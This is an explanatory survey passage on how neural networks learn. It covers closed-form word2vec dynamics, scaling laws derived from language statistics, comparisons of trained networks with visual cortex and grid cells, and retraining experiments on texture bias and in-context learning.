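Some statistics of language come close to the exact symmetry of clock arithmetic. The algorithm word2vec, published in 2013, trains a small network to give each word a vector, or list of numbers, so that words often found near each other get similar vectors. The vectors can complete analogies, although nobody trained the network to do this. For example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

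Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, simplified the objective slightly and then solved the whole course of training. The simplified network learns to approximate a table with one entry for each pair of words:

M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

P_ij is how often words i and j occur near each other, and P_i P_j is how often they would by chance. The entry is 0 for a pair that occurs together as often as expected by chance, 1 for a pair that does so three times as often, and −2 for a pair that never does. Gradient descent learns the modes of this table one after another, along the same S-shaped curves as in a deep linear network, until it has used all the available dimensions.

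They tested this on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200-dimensional vectors. The first three modes corresponded to people's names, government and geography, but modes around the hundredth had no recognisable topic. They also calculated word vectors directly from the table, without training. These vectors completed 66.3% of a standard set of analogies, compared with 68.0% for word2vec and 50.6% for the best earlier method of this kind. For this small network, word counts can almost replace training. As with deep linear networks, the solution determines the vectors only up to a rotation.

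*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) examines why analogies work by modeling each word as a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as male or plural. In this model, analogies are nearly perfect when every attribute has a weak effect on which words occur together, the effects are similar in size, and the vectors have at most one more dimension than there are attributes.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circle of months. They found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them, and hardly at all on which months they are. The four seasons are enough to show why this leads to a circle. Suppose the table has 1 for a season paired with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. Leaving aside the mode that is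 the same for all seasons, the modes in the order winter, spring, summer, autumn are:

| Mode | Strength |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.8 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 |

With the two strongest modes as coordinates, winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. The same calculation puts the twelve months on a circle with smaller ripples. Historical years, which do not wrap around, give an open curve, and American states give a distorted map. Karkada and colleagues found matching shapes in large language models, although their proofs cover only word vectors.

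They then deleted every month-month entry from the table. The months still formed a circle in the right order, once they left out the ambiguous word "May". Many other words are seasonal ("ski" tends to occur near "December", and "beach" near "August"), and these words carry enough information to restore the order. The circle is therefore a collective effect of much of the vocabulary.

Two later papers extend the approach. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses the finding that words occur together less often the further apart they are on a tree of concepts to derive how their vectors are arranged. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) generalises the argument about months to other kinds of symmetry. Context is harder to include, because word counts alone cannot predict its effects. In a language model, the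 vector for "May" depends on whether the surrounding text is about a month, and the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer as the model uses this information.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues, whose list of ingredients appeared in the first section, treat solutions like these as early parts of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. They group the evidence for it into five kinds:

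| Evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Cases that can be solved | Deep linear networks learn strong modes first |
| Informative limits | As layers become infinitely wide, training either reshapes the features or barely changes them, depending on how the output is scaled |
| Simple empirical laws | Error falls as a power of the amount of data, the size of the network or the computing power |
| Settings that can be separated | With the right scaling, the best learning rate for a narrow network also suits a wide one |
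| Behaviour shared across systems | Image generators with different architectures turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures |

Another empirical law relates the learning rate η to the curvature of the error. In the first section's example with the error (w − 3)², the weight never settled when η was 1. The curvature of that error is 2, which equals 2/η, the limit above which gradient descent on such a curve diverges. In real networks trained on all their data at every step, the curvature typically rises until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there. Researchers understand fairly well why it stops rising, but not why it rises.

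Most of these results concern averages over many weights or examples. Simon and colleagues chose such coarse quantities on purpose, because a fully detailed description would be as large as the thing it describes. The empirical laws show that networks have some useful summaries of the kind Lillicrap and Kording doubted, but nobody could use these laws to specify a network's weights without training it.

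Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect learning mechanics and interpretability to help each other. Interpretability researchers often assume, for example, that features correspond to directions and that only a few are active at once, and a theory of training could establish when this is true. Interpretability also gives theorists specific mechanisms to explain. In the case of modular addition, Morwani and colleagues set out to explain a mechanism that others had already found, so their theorem explained the Fourier features but did not predict them.

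Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. Some object that decades of work have not produced a theory. They reply that the most interesting phenomena are recent and that experiments are now cheap and fast, which is a reason to keep trying but not evidence of success. To the complaint that solvable networks are too primitive, they answer that partial theories are already useful. This is convincing for learning rates, which engineers do tune on small models and transfer to large ones. Others say that the field needs a theory of data instead, and Simon and colleagues agree that it needs both. The work on word vectors supports them, since it required both solving the training equations and discovering something about how months occur in text.

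The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people understand it. One reply is that human experts will probably remain involved. Another is that people who oversee AI need a theory they can follow themselves. The second reply is stronger because it would hold even if AI systems did most of the research.

### From loss curves to circuits

A useful empirical law for large models relates loss, the average error in predicting the next token, to the amount of training data. The part of the loss that more data can remove shrinks roughly as P^(−α), where P is the number of training tokens. Engineers usually estimate α by training a series of small models and extrapolating from their results.

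Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted α from two properties of the text. First, tokens that are n places apart are correlated, and the correlation fades as n^(−β). Second, a reader who sees more of the preceding text can predict the next token better, and the remaining avoidable uncertainty falls as n^(−γ). A sample of P tokens has random noise of about P^(−1/2), so a model can detect a correlation only if it is stronger than that. This limits the useful context to about P^(1/2β) tokens. Substituting this for n in the second law gives

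α = γ/(2β)

| Training text | γ | β | Predicted α | Avoidable loss left after using ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by language models) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 65% |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 72% |

Without any adjustment to α, the predictions agreed well with the loss of small language models trained from scratch. But counting every possible context is impractical, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ using trained language models rather than from the text alone. Several architectures gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

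The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context it can detect. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks, so the architecture matters even though it does not appear in the formula. The useful context in their experiments was only a few tens of tokens, while large commercial models handle over 100,000.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) offers a rival derivation. It starts from Zipf's law, that a few words are very common and most are rare, and derives a scaling law from how vocabulary grows with the length of a text. Cagnetta and colleagues consider its model of language highly stylised. They also mention experiments in which scaling laws appeared with data that had no explicit power laws, so a power law in the data may not be the only cause. Simon and colleagues conclude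 that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings, although they count this work as progress.

Even a perfect prediction of the loss would leave most of a model's behaviour unpredicted. In the example of the canary and the salmon, the total error falls throughout training, even while the error on whether salmon can fly rises until about 1.45τ. A language model's loss averages over far more varied predictions, so models with the same loss can have many different strengths and weaknesses.

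Particular circuits are even harder to predict. Modular addition comes closest to a circuit derived from the training recipe, but that derivation depended on every number playing the same role in the task. Most of what a large network computes has no such symmetry. Simon and colleagues point out that people train networks to distinguish dogs from cats because nobody can write down a formula for doing it from pixels, and without a mathematical description of the task, a theorist has nothing from which to derive the circuit.

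## The neuroscience programme and comparisons with brains

When nobody can write down a formula for a task, researchers can train a network on it and look at what the training produces. Neuroscientists use this method to study brains. They can't regrow an animal's visual cortex with a different objective, and they don't know which objective, if any, shaped it. But they can train an artificial network on a task the animal performs and compare the network with the animal's brain. If the network comes to resemble the brain, they infer that the brain is the way it is because the task requires it.

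### Objectives, learning rules and architectures for brains

In *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, Blake Richards, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) turned this method into a general programme. The programme follows the practice of engineers, who specify a network's objective, learning rule and architecture. Engineers let training determine what each unit computes because they don't know what it should compute.

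Neuroscientists have usually recorded from a cell, looked for a short description of what it responds to, and combined such descriptions into a model of the circuit. Richards and colleagues accept that this has worked for some small circuits, but doubt that it will work for large parts of the brain, where many cells respond to mixtures of things that can't be described in a short phrase. They would instead explain a brain area by finding its objective, learning rule and architecture.

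This doesn't require the brain to calculate an objective explicitly. It is enough if changes at its synapses, the connections between neurons, tend to reduce some quantity L. For small changes,

ΔL ≈ ∇L · Δθ

so the change in L is each weight's slope times the change in that weight, added up over all the weights. Suppose two weights have slopes of −6 and 2. Gradient descent would raise the first and lower the second. A cruder rule that raises both by 0.1 changes the error by −0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4, so the network still improves, although the second weight moves the wrong way. Many learning rules can therefore serve the same objective, and someone who has found the objective still has to find the rule.

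In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), Marblestone, Wayne and Kording had already proposed that the brain optimises many cost functions, which differ between areas and change during development. This is more realistic than a single objective but harder to test, because a poor match might only mean that the researcher tried the wrong cost function. Saxe and colleagues also complain that the programme gives neuroscientists few principles for deciding which designs to try. They think that, at worst, it would discard decades of knowledge about brains and turn theoretical neuroscience into ordinary AI research.

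### Predicting neurons in the visual cortex

The best-known comparison concerns the ventral visual stream, a chain of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. Signals pass from V1, which contains the edge-detecting simple cells, through V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). For *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques looked at 5,760 images. Each image showed an object from one of eight categories, such as chairs or faces, against an unrelated background. The objects varied widely in position, size and angle.

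The team then tested thousands of small networks on the same images. Each had one to three layers and 57 settings, such as the size of the patch that a unit responds to. The team picked the settings at random for 2,016 networks. Another 2,043 came from a search for settings that gave good categorisation, and 1,876 more came from a search for settings that gave good predictions of IT responses. To compare a network with a recording site, the team fitted a weighted sum of the network's outputs to the site's responses to some images, then used that sum to predict the site's responses to others.

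Networks that categorised objects better also tended to predict IT better. The correlation was 0.55 among the random networks and 0.78 among those selected for categorisation. The best categorisers predicted IT as well as the networks selected to predict it.

Yamins and colleagues next searched for a much more accurate network, using images of different objects in different categories. The resulting network had four layers and 1,250 outputs, and it matched human performance on the test images. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at the typical IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Explainable variance excludes the random variation between repeated showings of the same image. The layer below predicted 51.7% in V4, compared with 34.1% for the best alternative.

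The V4 result is more impressive than the IT result. Knowing only the category of each image is enough to predict IT responses to some extent, though significantly less well than the network does, but it predicts essentially nothing in V4. The team had selected the network for its top layer's performance, so the resemblance between its third layer and V4 doesn't follow simply from getting the categories right.

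The team trained the network without neural data, but did use recordings to fit the final weighted sum for each site. Saxe and colleagues note that people often forget that the filters in the thousands of small networks had random weights. The search adjusted the architecture and the range from which it drew those weights, and the team trained only a simple classifier to read the category from the outputs. The correlation between performance and brain match therefore came from selecting architectures, which is more like evolution than learning by gradient descent.

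### What training adds to the match

Comparisons between trained and untrained networks give a better idea of what learning contributes. In one human brain-scan study cited by Saxe and colleagues, training improved predictions by only about 5 to 10% for most visual areas. They also report that the most accurate networks explain about 60% of the variance in IT, while networks substantially worse at classifying images explain 5% less. An untrained network already scans the image with small filters and combines the results in stages, and a weighted sum fitted to brain data can use that structure to predict responses.

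Training makes more difference to whether a network's layers follow the order of processing in the brain. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* compared a network with recordings of where and when activity occurred in human brains. The architecture alone produced some similarity, but early layers matched early processing and late layers matched late processing only after the network had learned to categorise real-world images. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* found something similar in monkeys. For most training tasks, V4 matched a higher layer than V1 did. Both areas matched the same layer in an untrained network, but also in networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaw puzzles or locate vanishing points, so the choice of task mattered as well.

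However, a network can predict brain activity well without being trained on a task. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes networks trained only to reproduce brain scans, which predicted several visual areas about as well as the best task-trained networks. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks in the same way for areas V1 to V4. When they gave each area its own branch, the network predicted activity accurately without developing a hierarchy. A researcher who knew only how well these networks predicted brain activity might wrongly conclude that they had learned to recognise objects.

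Sexton and Love (2022) propose a stricter test in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*. If a layer corresponds to a brain area, the rest of the network should still recognise objects when the layer's activity is replaced with activity from that area. They found that even activity from early visual areas worked only when fed into a high layer. They conclude that the usual matches reflect variation that the brain and the network share but that doesn't matter for the task.

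The link between accuracy and brain match has also weakened as networks have improved. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Drew Linsley and colleagues, 2023) found that newer, more accurate networks predicted IT progressively less well. *Scaling laws for task-optimized models of the primate visual ventral stream* (Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf, 2025) tested over 600 networks trained under controlled conditions. As network size increased, the networks' behaviour kept getting closer to that of primates, but their match to neural recordings levelled off.

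Results were more favourable in another 2025 study, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, in which Joséphine Raugel and colleagues trained networks on unlabelled images and compared them with human brain recordings. Larger networks, longer training and images closer to what people normally see each increased the similarity. The two studies differ in species, recording method and objective, so they don't contradict each other directly. But the trend that Yamins and colleagues found among small networks can't be extended to every network that classifies photographs well. Beyond some level of accuracy, training a network to classify photographs better may teach it things that the visual system never needed to learn.

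### Why faces have their own part of the network

A researcher can pick one property of the brain and ask which kinds of training produce it in a network, rather than asking how much of the brain's activity the network predicts. *Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains* (Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs, 2023) recommends this approach for explaining why brains work the way they do. If a property appears in networks optimised for a task that people perform, optimisation for that task may be why people have it too. The inference is stronger when networks trained on other tasks lack the property.

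Their main example is face recognition. People have an area in the temporal lobe that responds specifically to faces, and nobody knows how it arises in a developing brain. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) first found that networks trained only on objects did poorly on faces, and vice versa. They then trained one network on both, using hundreds of thousands of images of more than 1,700 people and hundreds of kinds of object (Michalowski, 2022, *An optimized solution for face recognition*). The network had to name the person or kind of object in each image, and the labels did not mark which images were faces and which were objects.

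To test whether the network had separated the two tasks, the team removed the 20% of filters that mattered most for each task (Medical Xpress, 2022). Removing the face filters mainly harmed face recognition, and removing the object filters mainly harmed object recognition. The separation was weak in the first layers and grew in later ones, peaking at 0.75 on an index where 1 means complete separation (Medical Xpress, 2022). Face processing in the brain also begins in general-purpose visual areas and becomes specialised later.

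The control networks learned to recognise objects together with types of food or models of car, for which people don't seem to have special brain areas. These networks separated their tasks less, according to the abstract of a talk listed on World Wide. So the degree of separation depends on the tasks. Kanwisher concludes that people have a separate system for faces because that is what an optimised solution looks like.

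A rival explanation is that faces may get their own units because they resemble one another and differ from most other things in photographs, whether or not the network has to identify anyone. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes a network that learned only to tell each image apart from all the others, without labels and without being trained to recognise people. It still developed some units that responded most to faces and others that responded most to scenes. Silencing each group impaired recognition in a different and predictable way.

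To separate these explanations, a researcher has to vary the objective while keeping the amount of experience with faces the same. Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023) did this for behaviour in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*. People find it much harder to recognise faces that are upside down. Networks trained to identify faces had the same difficulty, but networks trained on objects did not, even when they saw as many faces and learned to detect them. The objective therefore had an effect beyond that of the images. A network trained to distinguish cars also did worse on upside-down cars, so the effect was not specific to faces.

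### Why a hard task might leave few solutions

Even a close match between a network and a brain needs an argument to link it to a shared cause. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) offer one, which they call the contravariance principle. Task A is harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B. The harder the task, the fewer systems can do it, so two systems that both succeed are more likely to be alike.

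In the first section's cash register example, longer receipts would rule out the network that adds only the two highest prices. Likewise, many different networks can distinguish two simple shapes on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Cao and Yamins therefore advise neuroscientists to start with difficult, realistic tasks instead of the simplified ones laboratories prefer. They also suggest using networks barely large enough for the task, because spare capacity allows more solutions.

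Cao and Yamins also argue that the network's success is unlikely to be a coincidence. The X-ray photographs of DNA would have been very unlikely to show the pattern they did if the molecule's structure had differed much from Watson and Crick's model. Cao and Yamins think the responses of visual neurons are equally hard to predict by luck, since there are vastly more ways to get them wrong than right. The earlier models that Yamins and colleagues tested all did clearly worse, as did layers of the network matched to the wrong brain area.

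The principle behind the first argument is true, and Cao and Yamins call it a tautology. But having fewer solutions doesn't make the remaining ones similar. As Marr pointed out, a cash register can add correctly with either binary or Arabic numerals. Cao and Yamins say that successful systems will be alike in "functionally relevant ways" and may differ in others. A neuroscientist who wants to learn about the brain from the network still has to find out which ways are functionally relevant.

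The argument from coincidence was stronger in 2014 than it is now, because it depends on different models failing to predict the brain's representations. *Beyond the reducing valve* cites a large comparison in which networks with very different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations almost equally well. They may all share a feature that explains their success, but then the objective of any particular network is not the explanation.

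Cao and Yamins also recognise that history can produce structures that no task required. A species may have ended up by accident with one of several good designs and kept it. There would then be no reason to expect an artificial network to resemble the animal. They say that researchers have to settle case by case whether a task is demanding enough.

The task must also be one the animal faces. Nayebi (2022), in *A Goal-Driven Approach to Systems Neuroscience*, reports that shallow networks predict activity in the visual cortex of mice better than deep ones. Low-resolution images and an objective without category labels also improved the match. These results make sense for an animal that has blurry vision and doesn't need to distinguish fine-grained categories such as dog breeds, and they show how the programme can give different explanations for different species.

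### The dispute over grid cells

A rat's entorhinal cortex contains grid cells. Each one fires when the rat is at any of many places in a room, and those places form a triangular lattice. In 2018 two teams reported similar units in networks trained on path integration, which means tracking one's position from one's own speed and direction.

Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained networks to report their coordinates. Some units became active at locations that formed a regular grid, though in a square arena the grids were square instead of triangular. Andrea Banino and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to produce the activity of simulated place cells, which each fire in one part of the room, and of head-direction cells, which signal which way the head is pointing. About a quarter of the units in one layer resembled grid cells, and their grids were triangular. To get this result,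 the team had to switch off units at random during training.

Ben Sorscher, Gabriel Mel and colleagues explained the difference in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells through the lens of pattern formation* (2019). If each simulated place cell is excited in the middle of its patch and inhibited in a ring around it, waves of one wavelength are the most useful for reproducing the place cells. Training favours these waves, much as it favours the strongest modes in a deep linear network. This determines the pattern's spacing but not its shape, because the waves can run in any direction.

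The grid's shape depends on whether a unit's activity can be negative. Two waves of height 1 crossing at right angles add up to a square pattern that ranges from −2 to 2. Three such waves at 60 degrees to one another can add up to a triangular pattern with peaks of 3 and troughs of only −1.5. If activity can't fall below zero, patterns with high peaks and shallow troughs have an advantage, so the resulting grid is triangular.

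In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete (2022) argued that path integration had little to do with the emergence of grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different settings. Most learned to track their position, but only about a tenth of those developed anything like grid cells, and networks that reported position as plain coordinates developed none. Triangular grids appeared only when the simulated place cells had the right ring of inhibition, for which Schaeffer and colleagues saw little biological evidence. The spacing of the grid depended on the width the researchers chose for the place cells' responses. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the designers already knew what grid cells look like and had in effect built them into the networks.

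Sorscher, Mel, Nayebi and colleagues replied the same year in *When and why grid cells appear or do not appear in trained path integrators*. They argued that grid cells emerge reliably under the conditions that the 2019 theory specifies and fail to emerge otherwise. On this view, many of the 11,000 networks lacked grid cells because the theory predicts none for their settings. The figure of a tenth therefore reflects which settings the critics chose, and doesn't measure the chance that a path-integrating brain would have grid cells.

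The reply is convincing about the artificial networks. The theory predicts which recipes will produce grids, which makes it a good genetic explanation of the units in those networks. It doesn't support the simpler claim that rats have grid cells *because* they need to track their position, since thousands of networks tracked their position without them. To apply the theory to rats, someone would have to show that the rat's brain meets the same conditions, including the ring of inhibition, and explain where the rat's place cells come from, since the networks received theirs ready-made.

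### Capacities that nothing optimised

Participants in the dispute over grid cells assumed that the brain was optimised for navigation. Elber-Dorozko argues in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience* that researchers make this assumption too easily. Brains do many things that neither evolution nor learning selected for, just as hearts make thumping sounds but exist because they pump blood.

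Elber-Dorozko imagines a scientist who sees a light bulb for the first time and notices that it gives off heat. The scientist builds a radiator, which is an excellent heater, and proposes it as a model of the bulb. The two behave alike in some ways, since both warm up when connected to electricity. But the scientist has missed that people designed the bulb to give light, which is why it has a thin filament inside a glass container. Similarly, someone who tried to explain a coffee machine's noise by building a good noise-maker would be unlikely to think of grinding beans.

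Chess is an example in humans, whose brains did not evolve to play it. Programs now beat the world's best players, but it would be very surprising if brains played chess by the same computation as a program designed only for chess. Elber-Dorozko makes a similar point about capacities that are too broad or too specific to have had their own optimisation process. Navigation, for instance, may be too broad if finding one's way home draws on several skills that were optimised separately.

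Elber-Dorozko argues that a good match with brain activity does not settle the matter, because researchers have found significant correlations even between models and systems designed to compute something quite different. The networks trained only on brain scans support this argument, since they match the brain well without having learned any of its tasks. Researchers therefore still need evidence about what evolution and learning favoured, however good the correlation.

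The objection still allows training to explain side effects, provided that researchers train the network on the tasks that produce them. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, studied why people see faces in clouds and electrical sockets, a tendency that evolution presumably did not select for. They trained networks on different combinations of identifying faces, detecting faces, categorising objects and detecting objects. Networks whose training included categorising objects represented illusory faces in a more human-like way.

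### Identifying a learning rule from activity

A match between a trained network and a brain doesn't apply equally to every part of the network's design and training. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues ask researchers to specify which features of a model they attribute to the brain. A researcher might claim, for example, that the visual system shares the network's sequence of stages but not its learning rule. They think that much of the disagreement over whether networks explain vision arises because researchers leave this unstated or mean different things by "explain".

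Most comparisons reveal less about the learning rule than about the other ingredients. Backpropagation sends error signals back through the network using exact copies of the forward weights, and nobody knows how a brain would maintain such copies. Researchers have therefore invented rules that don't need them. Feedback alignment sends the errors back through random weights, and information alignment gradually adjusts the backward weights during training.

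In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) asked what an experimenter would have to measure to tell which learning rule a system uses. They ran 1,056 training experiments with these two rules and two versions of backpropagation, covering ten architectures and four tasks in vision and hearing. Throughout training they recorded summary statistics, such as the average and spread of the weights or of the units' activity. They then trained a classifier to identify the learning rule from those statistics.

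With complete and noiseless measurements, the best classifier was right more than 99% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did nearly as well on architectures absent from its training data. The rules left distinct traces even when they produced equally accurate networks.

Real experiments record only a tiny fraction of neurons, and with noise. Nayebi and colleagues simulated these limits in one architecture and tested whether the classifier could distinguish feedback alignment from information alignment, where guessing would be right half the time.

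| What the experimenter measures | All units, no noise | 0.003% of units, strongest noise |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths of the connections | 89% | 52% |
| Activity of the units | 86% | 82% |
| How each layer's output changes with its input | 95% | 48% |

Activity was by far the best source of information under realistic conditions, although it was slightly worse than the others under perfect ones. This is encouraging because activity is the easiest to measure with electrodes, and recording a few hundred neurons might be enough.

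However, the classifier was trained on networks whose learning rule was known, and it could output only four rules. If the brain uses a different rule, the classifier would still output one of those four. It also performed poorly when the networks' objective changed from one using labelled images to one using unlabelled images, and nobody knows the brain's objective.

A few measurements spread widely over training were also more useful than the same number taken close together, and a classifier that had seen only one third of training did worse on the other two thirds. Nayebi and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of averaged responses from the IT cortex of adult macaques, which could not distinguish many kinds of learning rule even when the architecture was fixed. To identify the rule, experimenters would need to record from an animal repeatedly while it learns, but most comparisons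 between networks and brains use animals that have already learned to see.

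## Retraining with one ingredient changed

Researchers can test a genetic explanation by counterfactual retraining, which means training a network again with one ingredient changed and checking whether some property changes too. Olshausen and Field did this when they kept their objective and replaced natural photographs with artificial images. Dobs and colleagues varied the task and kept the number of faces the same.

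### Designing the comparison

The experiment needs a question that includes an alternative, such as "Why does this network recognise cats by their fur rather than their outline?" Asking only why it recognises cats is too vague, because many changes to the recipe would stop it from doing so. The researcher changes one ingredient, keeps the amounts of data and computing the same, trains each version with several random seeds, and compares how often each version produces networks that rely on fur rather than outline.

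Take the network that learns to total receipts and might add either every price or only the two highest. Suppose someone trains 20 networks from different seeds on each of five recipes, with these invented results:

| Architecture takes in the whole receipt | Long receipts in the data | Weight decay | Networks that add every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 0 of 20 |
| Yes | No | No | 2 of 20 |
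| Yes | No | Yes | 11 of 20 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 20 of 20 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 20 of 20 |

In these runs, an architecture that takes in the whole receipt is necessary but not sufficient for a network to add every price. With that architecture, training on long receipts is sufficient but not necessary, since 13 of the 40 networks trained without them also add every price. Weight decay is neither necessary nor sufficient, but when the receipts are short, it raises the share of networks that add every price from 10% to 55%. An experiment that used only long receipts would show no effect from weight decay.

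The table also shows why the researcher needed more than one seed per condition. With only one network trained with weight decay and one without, both on short receipts, the comparison would have shown the benefit only about half the time (0.55 × 0.9 ≈ 0.50). About 5% of the time, weight decay would have seemed harmful.

Changing one property of the training data without changing others is harder than changing a setting like weight decay. A thousand short receipts with an average of 1.5 items contain 1,500 prices, while a thousand receipts with six items contain 6,000. Keeping the number of prices equal would leave only 250 long receipts. Longer sums are also harder to learn. If the long receipts make a difference, one comparison can't show whether the cause is their length, the extra prices or the added difficulty.

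Removing text from a language model's training data raises the same problem, because it leaves less to train on. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out text related to dangerous biology, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. Every model still trained on 550 billion tokens, but the filtered models reached that total by training on some passages twice.

### Texture and shape

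In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and image networks on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a knife with the texture of an elephant. People tended to answer "knife" and the networks "elephant". In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Hermann, Chen and Kornblith looked for the ingredient responsible for the networks' reliance on texture.

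The measure, shape bias, is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. ResNet-50, a widely used network, matched the shape in 11.7% of its answers and the texture in 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7/(11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%.

Researchers first checked whether image networks favor texture over shape because they are bad at learning shapes. They trained some networks to name the large letter in figures such as an H made of tiny Fs, and others to name the small letters. The networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. AlexNet, a 2012 image network, even needed fewer examples and less time to learn the large letter. The bias toward texture therefore had to come from something about training on ordinary photographs.

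One suspect was a standard trick for getting more out of a set of photographs. At each step, the training code cuts a random piece out of the photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A small piece of a cat shows fur but not the outline of the animal. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, shape bias rose in all four architectures they tried, and in ResNet-50 it rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. They also went back to random crops and added other alterations one after another:

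| Alteration, added to those above it | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the area | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations applied to more of the images | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The last row changes the amount of training as well as the images, so 55.2% is a better measure of what the alterations did.

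The objective also affected shape bias. When AlexNet was trained to tell how far a photograph had been rotated, its shape bias was 47.0%, compared with 29.8% when it was trained on labels. This may be because many textures look much the same at any angle and so don't help with the task. For ResNet-50, an objective called SimCLR, which trains a network to represent altered copies of the same photograph similarly, gave 37.0% instead of 21.9%. But SimCLR's alterations include colour distortion and blur, and when Hermann and colleagues trained a network on labels with the same alterations, its shape bias reached 40.4%. The altered images, rather than the objective, therefore probably produced SimCLR's increase.

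Changing the architecture had less effect on shape bias. A version of ResNet-50 that replaced the small filters with attention, which weighs nearby parts of the image by their content as well as their position, had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for a matched network with filters. CORnet-S, whose designers modelled it on the primate visual system, scored 20.3%. This is a problem for the comparisons between networks and brains, because people rely mostly on shape.

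Hermann and colleagues conclude that the training data are the most important factor. This is true of the changes they made, but the ranking depends on how much they changed each ingredient. They compared strong distortions of the images with fairly conventional architectures, and a more radical architecture might have had a larger effect.

### Data that produce in-context learning

Large language models can often pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This ability, called in-context learning, surprised researchers because nobody had explicitly trained for it. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested whether certain statistical properties of language could be responsible.

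The researchers used images instead of text because images let them control the statistics of the data. Their data set contained 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets. Each training sequence had eight characters with number labels, followed by a ninth character for the network to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could succeed by storing the labels in its weights. In some sequences, called bursty, the ninth character had also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could find the answer there instead. Words in real text are bursty too, since a rare name that appears once on a page is likely to appear again.

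The test of in-context learning used two characters that the network had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned to them at random. Four examples of each character came before the question. Labels learned in training were useless for this test, and guessing would be right half the time.

In-context learning improved as the share of bursty sequences rose and as the number of different characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each character rarer. Both properties were necessary. In-context learning improved further when each character had several possible labels, as many words have several meanings.

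Networks that became better at in-context learning usually became worse at remembering labels. Language models can do both, so Chan and colleagues looked for training data that would produce both abilities. They made the frequency of the xth most common character proportional to 1/x^α. If α is 0, all characters are equally common, and if α is 1, the first is ten times as common as the tenth. The network had both abilities when α was about 1, which is also roughly the value for words in natural languages. It stored labels for the common characters and relied on context for the rare ones.

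All these networks were transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, in which each position in a sequence can draw directly on all earlier positions. Chan and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a running summary. These had the same depth and number of weights, but none did better than chance at in-context learning, despite a broad search over settings. (Other researchers have altered the transformer itself to find out which circuit is responsible.)

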